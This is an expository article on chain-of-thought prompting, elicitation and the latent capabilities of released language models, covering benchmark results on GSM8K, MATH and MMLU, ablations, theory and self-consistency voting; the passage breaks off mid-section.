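# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and the Hidden Capabilities of Released Models

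## Language models, prompts and the scores published at release

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It cuts its input into tokens, which are short units such as a common word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a comma. It then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. An answer of fifty tokens takes fifty rounds, and the model cannot delete a token it has already written.

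The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine the result of this calculation. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. The developer runs the program over a very large body of text and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. Once the developer stops training and releases the model, users' questions do not change the weights. A developer may train the model further and publish the result, but that is a new version with new weights. So two people who use the same version a year apart run the same calculation, and if the second gets better answers, it is because of what she gives the model or what she does with its output.

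### Prompts and few-shot examples

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate an English word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. The examples do not change the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

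Brown and colleagues left open whether examples in the prompt teach the model something new or only clarify which existing skill the tester wants. If they only clarify, the ability was already in the weights and the zero-shot score missed it. Brown and colleagues also noted that a bare instruction can confuse a person, since someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what to include. The gain from examples tended to grow with model size, so a tester who used only bare instructions would have underrated the largest models most.

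### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model produces probabilities, and the tester has to choose a rule for turning them into text. Greedy decoding takes the single most probable token at every step, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ between runs. A setting called temperature, *t*, controls how adventurous the draw is. If *u_i* is the raw score that the model gives to token *i*, the probability of drawing that token is

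*p_i* = exp(*u_i* / *t*) / Σ_j exp(*u_j* / *t*)

As *t* approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Suppose a model is about to write the last digit of an answer and assigns a probability of 60% to 7, 30% to 6 and 10% to 8. Greedy decoding always writes 7. Sampling at temperature 1 writes 6 in about three runs out of ten, and at temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. If 6 is the right answer, a tester who uses greedy decoding records a failure and doesn't learn that the model gave the correct digit a 30% probability.

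*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) covers six decoding rules, of which only greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic. Beam search carries several candidate continuations forward and returns the most probable. The choice of rule can matter a good deal in open-ended writing. In the experiments of *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), beam search made good models produce bland text that got stuck in loops, while random draws from the more probable tokens gave much better prose. For questions with one right answer, the early testers mostly used greedy decoding or something close to it.

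### GSM8K, MATH and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Much of the evidence on hidden capabilities comes from three benchmarks published in 2020 and 2021. Models of that time did badly on all three, but today's leading models score near the maximum.

GSM8K is the easiest for a person. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write about 8,500 grade-school word problems and kept 1,000 of them for the test. In one problem, which also appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The solution takes two steps (48 / 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72), and other problems need up to eight. The grader checks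 only the final number, so an answer of 72 counts as correct even if the reasoning is faulty.

Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but their models could not. They first fine-tuned the models, training them further on solved problems from the same collection, and a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters then scored 20.6%. Extrapolating across model sizes, they estimated that a score of 80% would require 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has. Two years later, in *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 81.5% with the help of synthetic training problems whose solutions were Python programs. This shows that extrapolating from model size can give badly wrong estimates, though it is not an example of an ability hidden in old weights, because the model needed new training.

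MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and kept 5,000 for testing. In one of the simpler problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles, or two of different colours in six ways, so the answer is 7. Every official solution puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the answer in the model's box with the official one and ignores differences in notation, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

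Six university students tried 20 MATH problems by hand. One who does not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The highest score came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on extra mathematics. That score was still the best published result on MATH in August 2021. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% with a few-shot prompt.

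MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general and professional knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. One question is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). The model writes no explanation. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model's choice is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as the next token. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, which earns 25%. The largest got 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

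### What a release score measures

A release score is the benchmark result published with a new model, obtained with the prompt and settings of the time. It depends on the model, the prompt, the decoding method and the budget, meaning how many tokens the model may write and how many attempts it gets, whereas the number of parameters is a property of the model alone. The early scores came from quite different combinations of these.

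| Model and benchmark | Prompt | How the tester obtained the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, MATH | 8 problems with answers, no worked solutions | Temperature 0, at most 20 tokens | 5.2% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned, MATH | Problem, then a request for the final answer | Beam search | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned, MATH | Problem, then a request for a full solution | Beam search | 5.3% |
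| GPT-3 6B, fine-tuned, GSM8K | Problem only | One written solution at temperature 0, with a calculator | 20.6% |
| GPT-3 175B, MMLU | No examples | Most probable of four letters | about 37.7% |
| GPT-3 175B, MMLU | Up to 5 examples | Most probable of four letters | 43.9% |

For the GPT-3 result in the first row, Hendrycks and colleagues left worked solutions out of the prompt for lack of space and capped the answer at 20 tokens, which is enough to write "7" but far too few to work through the problem about Tom's marbles. The 5.2% therefore measures how often GPT-3 could answer a competition problem without writing out any steps. The researchers also tested whether writing out a solution first helps, but only on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, which they attributed to early mistakes derailing the later steps. That result could not settle whether writing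 out a solution would help GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

Published work often leaves out the settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Some recent models have a mode for reasoning at length before answering, which users can turn on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed which setting was used. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without these details is really a claim about a testing configuration.

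Even rewording a question changes a model's score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested a range of models on paraphrases of the same questions. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the share of questions a model got right consistently across phrasings and the share it got right under at least one. Some of the higher figure must be luck, because every extra phrasing is another chance to guess correctly, so it is a generous estimate of what a model could do if asked in the right way.

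### Elicitation and latent capability

Elicitation is everything people do to a finished model to get its best performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sort the methods into five types: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work on a task), choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating new training data. Some of these involve light fine-tuning, which changes the weights a little but still counts as elicitation because it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

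Safety testers care about this because a malicious user may find a trick that the testers did not try. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) says the aim is to avoid underestimating what models, and the people who misuse them, can achieve. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. It also warns that elicitation can overfit, which means that a tester adjusts the method so closely to one set of questions that the gain does not carry over to others. Overfitting makes a model look more able than it is. The guidance advises grading every model the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to learn what each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals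 little about it.

A latent capability is performance that a model's fixed weights can reach with better elicitation but that nobody saw at release. In a well-known example, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models by adding written steps to the examples in the prompt. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of how well elicitation methods work, observes that latent capabilities have been discovered in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. Nobody can list a model's latent capabilities on the day it comes out, because each one becomes visible only when somebody finds a method that elicits it. A failed search is some evidence that a capability is absent, and that evidence is stronger the harder people looked.

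### Forecasts built on release scores

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. Useful forecasts give probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the best MATH score will exceed 30% by the end of June next year. Forecasters rely on release scores because they are public, dated and numerical, and because forecasts are often checked against later release scores. The simplest method is to draw a line through the existing scores and extend it.

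Hendrycks and colleagues did this for MATH, with model size in place of time. They assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by a constant amount, and concluded that 40% accuracy would take about 10^35 parameters. The estimate can be roughly reproduced from GPT-2's scores, which were 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points takes about 26 more tenfold increases, from 10^9 to 10^35 parameters. The projection depends on a difference of 1.5 points, or 75 of the 5,000 test problems, and on one way of asking the questions.

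Forecasts can fail because better models arrive early. On MMLU, forecasters had expected 63.4% by June 2023, but DeepMind's Chinchilla model reached 67.6% with five examples in the prompt in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The forecast for MATH in the same contest missed by much more. Chinchilla had new weights, so its result didn't change the scores of earlier models. When an old model's score rises, its earlier score was too low, and so was the starting point of any trend line based on it.

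That raises two questions. The first is whether a release score is a floor, meaning that better elicitation can raise the model's score but the model will not do worse. Leaked test questions and over-tuned prompts can inflate a release score, which gives reason for doubt. The second is how to grade forecasts if release scores are floors. Someone who said in 2021 that no existing model could pass 20% on MATH was right by every score published at the time, but might be wrong a year later even if nobody had trained a new model.

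## Chain-of-thought prompting

Solving multi-step word problems is the best-documented latent capability of early language models. Models from 2020 and 2021 mostly failed at these problems when they had to answer at once, but the largest solved many more when the prompt led them to write out their working first. Researchers call the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, and chain-of-thought prompting means eliciting those steps through the prompt alone.

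### Asking for steps before 2022

In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, posted examples in which the model got arithmetic right after a player told a character to work through the problem step by step. Players chose which examples to post, so the posts do not show how often such prompts worked.

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described a similar trick in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). They added the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure its effect across a benchmark. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested the sentence on MultiArith, a benchmark of short arithmetic word problems. It raised the accuracy of one GPT-3 version from 17.7% to 72.2%.

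*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) instead relied mostly on training models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For example, models predicted the output of a Python program better when they first wrote down what each line would compute. Cobbe and colleagues had also fine-tuned their GSM8K models on written solutions. By the end of 2021, researchers knew that models could learn to use written steps. It was much less clear whether a large model without such training would produce useful steps if its prompt merely contained a few examples of them.

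### The experiment by Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues tested this in January 2022 by comparing two few-shot prompts that used the same questions and differed only in the example answers. The table shows a shortened version of their illustration.

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
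| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many are left? | The same |
| Model's output | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, so 3 remained. With 6 more, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

With the standard prompt, the model must give the final number almost immediately after reading the question. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it imitates the format of the example and so writes the intermediate result, 3, before the final number.

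The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight for every arithmetic benchmark except a multiple-choice one. They tested five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Each model used greedy decoding, so it had one attempt per question.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, standard prompt | GSM8K, with steps |
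|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |

With eight examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM model scored 56.9% on GSM8K, narrowly beating the previous best result of 55%. The earlier result came from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solved problems and paired with a verifier, a second model that judges candidate answers.

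The GPT-3 models in this table are later versions of the ones OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI had fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and the researchers presumed their sizes. The table therefore doesn't directly show what the 2020 weights could do. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 models, and their accuracy also rose steeply with size once they wrote out steps.

#### Model size

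Wei and colleagues' results suggest that chain-of-thought prompting usually lowered accuracy in models below about 10 billion parameters, and that the size at which it began to help differed between model families. They concluded that the gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters, but PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its GSM8K score and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. LaMDA, at more than twice that size, gained only 7.8 points on GSM8K. The GPT-3 series has no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so its results can't be used to locate a threshold.

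The small models wrote fluent chains of thought that did not make sense, and they often repeated themselves or never gave an answer the grading program could read. This probably explains why GPT-2 did worse on MATH when Hendrycks and colleagues asked it for full solutions. It had 1.5 billion parameters, which is in the size range where writing out steps lowers accuracy.

The larger models mostly failed for other reasons. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a missing step. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces, while the 540-billion model converted the feet to inches and got 8. Calculation errors mattered less. When the researchers passed the equations to a calculator, the largest PaLM model's score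 rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

Chain-of-thought prompting also changes the trend across model sizes, which matters for forecasting. From 62 to 540 billion parameters, PaLM's GSM8K score rose 8.3 points with the standard prompt and 27 points with chain-of-thought prompting. Extrapolating from standard-prompt scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MATH, would have underestimated both the starting performance and the gain from scaling.

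Wei and colleagues concluded that a score from standard prompting is only a lower bound on what a large model can do. An anecdote in their appendix illustrates the same point for chain-of-thought prompts. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third researcher's prompt the model did it perfectly. Without that prompt, the obvious conclusion would have been that the model lacked the ability.

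### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out which parts produce its effect. Wei and colleagues ran three ablations and reported detailed figures for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the model scored 6.5% with the standard prompt and 14.3% when the prompt's examples included reasoning steps.

In the first ablation, the examples contained only an equation before the answer, with no words, and accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K therefore does not come simply from writing down the equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the result as 6. The equation wrongly takes 25% of the 20 minutes, though it happens to equal 9, the right answer. Prompted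 for steps in words, LaMDA worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. Equations alone did help on easier benchmarks, whose problems take one or two steps.

The second ablation replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. It tested whether the model simply benefits from the extra computation of writing more tokens. Accuracy was 6.4%, about the same as with no dots, so length alone didn't produce the gain here. Extra tokens without content might still help a model trained to use them, which these models were not.

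In the third variant, the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, and accuracy was 6.1%. The steps therefore have to come before the answer to help, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate results it has written. If the steps only prompted the model to recall relevant knowledge or showed it what kind of problem it faced, their position should matter little.

Examples with steps written by the two other people scored 15.5% and 17.6% with the same model. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, and crowd workers' solutions from the GSM8K training set scored 12.6% or 12.7%, depending on the set of examples. The prompt's wording therefore changed the size of the gain, but every version at least roughly doubled the standard score.

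LaMDA gained only about eight points, so these comparisons are between rather low scores. Wei and colleagues also ran the ablations on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gained far more from reasoning steps, and again none of the three ablations came close to the full method on GSM8K.

### "Let's think step by step"

A model given eight worked examples may still be learning the method from the prompt. Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. They gave the model the question, started its answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. Then they gave the model its own text back, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number from its reply. They used the same opening sentence for every task and greedy decoding throughout.

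| Prompt for GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| 8 examples without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| 8 examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy by about 30 points, compared with 38 points for eight worked examples. The same sentence raised the accuracy of PaLM with 540 billion parameters from 12.5% to 43.0%. Brown and colleagues left open in 2020 whether examples in a prompt teach a model something or only clarify what the tester wants. The sentence contains no arithmetic and no demonstration, so clarification is the better explanation for most of the gain from examples. The remaining 8 points or so may come from teaching, or the examples may just specify the desired format more precisely.

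The content of the sentence mattered. Of 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith, those that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. Irrelevant ones such as "Abrakadabra!" stayed at or below the 17.7% that the bare question got. (How much wording can move a score in general is a subject of its own.)

Some gains in the same experiments did not come from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some inference, the sentence appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the grading program often could not find a usable answer. When the researchers changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, accuracy without the sentence was 54.3%, and the improvement disappeared. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change. On GSM8K, accuracy was then 12.5% without the sentence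 and 40.5% with it.

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on tasks beyond arithmetic in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022). They built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection contributed by many researchers. Earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater on any of the 23. With worked steps in the prompt, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 and Codex on 17. The researchers concluded that the original BIG-Bench evaluations, which had used examples without steps, substantially underestimated the models.

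### Why written steps help

All these models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters has 96, and it runs the text through them once to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one has to spread over successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can do per token.

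Writing out steps removes this limit. When the model writes "3 apples remained", the next round of calculation can start from that result with all 96 layers available again. If a model has *L* layers and writes *T* tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from about *L* layers to about *L* × (*T* + 1). For GPT-3 and a 50-token solution, that is 96 × 51, or 4,896 layers in sequence. Only the written tokens connect one round to the next, so the model must write down its intermediate results for this to work. This fits the ablations, since a row of dots adds rounds but no intermediate results, and reasoning written after the answer can't affect it.

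Several researchers have turned this intuition into theorems. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions or solves linear equations directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, whereas a constant-size transformer can solve such problems by writing out the derivation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant-depth transformer that writes *T* steps can solve roughly whatever a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps. The model gains little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm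 of the input length, but substantially if it grows in proportion to the length. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These proofs rest on assumptions that limit what they imply about a particular model:

- The depth of the network stays fixed while the problems become longer and longer. The theorems describe growth, and they don't give the length at which a 96-layer model fails.
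- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, typically a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length.
- The negative results, that direct answers can't work, depend on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The usual one is that circuits of constant depth cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.
- The positive results show that suitable weights exist. They do not show that training on web text finds them.

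GSM8K problems take at most eight steps, and the theory doesn't rule out a 96-layer network doing eight steps internally. The theorems therefore explain why written steps can help, but they don't predict GPT-3's 31-point gain.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when newer models need written steps. The researchers used models released by Qwen that DeepSeek had then trained to imitate the long solutions of its DeepSeek-R1 model. They cut each solution off at various points and forced the model to answer immediately. On 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the largest model answered roughly a fifth correctly in English, French or Chinese before it had written any reasoning, and accuracy rose steadily as they revealed more of the solution. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how early correct answers emerge,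 it scored 0.75 for English. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition, the score was 0.18, and correct answers before the end of the solution were rare. The researchers found signs that the models had memorised some of the problems, so the early answers on GSM8K partly reflect memory. The contrast would be expected if the models can do short calculations internally but not long ones, although harder problems could produce it for other reasons too.

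### Where steps do little or no good

By 2024 many researchers assumed that a chain of thought improves nearly any task that involves reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked this assumption against the literature. They screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gains were concentrated in three kinds of task:

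| Type of task | Average gain from steps |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as tracking a coin through several flips | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| All others together | 0.7 points |

Sprague and colleagues did not count the 0.7 points as a success, because writing out reasoning steps takes more computation and a fair test would give the direct method an equal budget. They also found that many apparent exceptions, where steps helped outside mathematics and logic, still depended on logical or numerical reasoning. The largest was BIG-Bench Hard, which includes a navigation task that is mainly a matter of counting paces.

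They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, with almost no gain on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. On MMLU, questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. So the MMLU scores from 2020, which came from the probabilities of four letters, probably understate the models' ability in mathematics but are roughly accurate for law or history. GPT-3 got its MATH score with 20 tokens per answer, and mathematics is where a lack of steps lowers scores the most.

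To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. The models first wrote a short Python program as a plan for each GSM8K problem. They then stated the program's result at once, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain came from working through the program step by step, and little came from having a plan. The interpreter did better still in most settings, and Sprague and colleagues called chain of thought a poor but universal substitute for such tools. These results agree with the theory of serial computation, since execution is the part in which each operation needs the previous result. The interpreter's advantage also means that the best chain-of-thought score in mathematics is below what the same weights can reach with an interpreter.

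Their study almost entirely omits long-horizon planning, and some of the models may have seen test questions in training. In the commonsense, knowledge and soft-reasoning categories, chain-of-thought prompting still gave a statistically significant gain for 59 model-dataset pairs, about a third of those tested. Nearly half of these were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics questions account for the gain, but others were on murder mysteries and StrategyQA, which both involve several inferences.

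Chain-of-thought prompting can also lower accuracy. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and Codex fell from 82.3% to 77.9%. GPT-3 also lost about two points on arithmetic problems that need only one operation. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar fall on CommonsenseQA and examined some of the errors. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house" instead of the expected answer, a child's room. On another question, it found three of the five options sensible and named all three. In cases like these, the written reasoning is sensible but leads the model away from the option that people find most natural. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes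 results in which chain-of-thought prompts lowered accuracy on a range of cognitive psychology tasks, for ordinary models and more markedly for models that already reason by default.

### Models that write steps unprompted

Since 2022 developers have trained models to write out reasoning steps instead of relying on prompts to elicit them. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces this change from Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text whose output had a marked section for working, through OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Developers trained the later models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded outputs that ended in a correct answer. It is disputed whether this training adds ability or only makes existing ability easier to reach. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before every answer, often in a part of the output that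 users can't see in full.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that the minimum model size at which chain of thought works keeps falling as developers fine-tune models for it. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the GSM8K score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%. Models with 7 billion parameters now write usable step-by-step solutions without being asked for the steps.

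The old prompts help such models less, and the worked examples can hurt their performance. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, from the French developer Mistral, is specialised for mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are general-purpose.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with GSM8K's worked examples |
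|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence still added 2.3 points for the first two models, compared with 30 for GPT-3 in 2022. Llama gained 14 points because it did not always reason before answering. On a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, then wrote the parts of the correct calculation (6 and 9), but still ended with 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got the correct answer, 15.

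Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the style and format of other solutions distracts a model that already has a good method. Most of the loss disappeared when they used the models' own solutions as examples, which supports this explanation. Mistral used worked examples to obtain Mathstral's published GSM8K score of 77.1%, so a tester who entered only the problem would have found a better model than that score suggested. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce the 77.1% and got a lower score with that method. Their study covers one benchmark and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger models. But *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that traditional worked examples are largely ineffective for current open-source models.

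Chain-of-thought instructions seem to make no difference to full reasoning models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a request for just the answer, a detailed chain-of-thought instruction, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts. Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement, but the chain-of-thought prompt did not help two small models that scored around 60% either.

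The reasoning steps still matter. Ku also switched off the reasoning phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it, and accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions. The models had kept reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single letter, because they reason before they begin the visible answer.

The prompt can still influence how long a model reasons when the product sets the reasoning time automatically. The life-science guide describes asking ChatGPT to count the references in a document. In one conversation it reasoned for less than five seconds and got the count wrong, and in another it took about 400 seconds and got it right. The guide therefore recommends telling the model to think hard, though a single example is weak evidence. Developers also offer a more direct control. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on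 processor design, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from none to maximum. Testers need such a setting to compare a new model with GPT-3's direct answers from 2020, but six of the eight models in Ku's experiment did not have one.

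## Self-consistency and majority voting

Wei and colleagues gave each model one attempt per question, with greedy decoding. In March 2022, several of the same researchers introduced self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for each question and submits the most frequent final answer (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). It raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4% with the same weights and prompt.

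### The procedure

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt followed by the question.
2. Sample many outputs at a temperature above zero, so that they can differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each output. For arithmetic, a small program takes the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignores the reasoning.
4. Count the answers and submit the most frequent one.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

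If *a_i* is the final answer of the *i*-th sample, the method submits

*â* = argmax_a Σ_i 1(*a_i* = *a*)

Here 1(*a_i* = *a*) equals 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*.

The vote estimates how probable each answer is over all the ways of reaching it. Write *x* for the prompt and question and *r* for a chain of thought. The probability that the model ends with answer *a* is

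*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ_r *P*(*r*, *a* | *x*)

Marginalising means summing over a variable to remove it, and here the sum removes the reasoning path. Nobody can list every possible chain, but each sample is a random draw of a chain and its answer, so the share of samples that end in *a* estimates the sum. Suppose the most probable chain for Henry's problem has a probability of 2% and ends in 40, while 500 other chains each have a probability of 0.1% and end in 25. Greedy decoding would probably follow the first chain and answer 40, although a sampled chain has a 50% chance of ending in 25.

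Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole output. With raw probabilities, PaLM scored only 59.9% on GSM8K, probably because longer texts have lower probabilities, so a few short chains decided the vote. With probabilities corrected for length, it scored 74.1%, about the same as with an unweighted vote, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its chains, right or wrong.

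### Results in 2022

The researchers tested four models, including GPT-3, which they tested in two versions. They reused the eight worked examples from Wei and colleagues, sampled 40 outputs per question, and averaged the results over ten runs. The temperature was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
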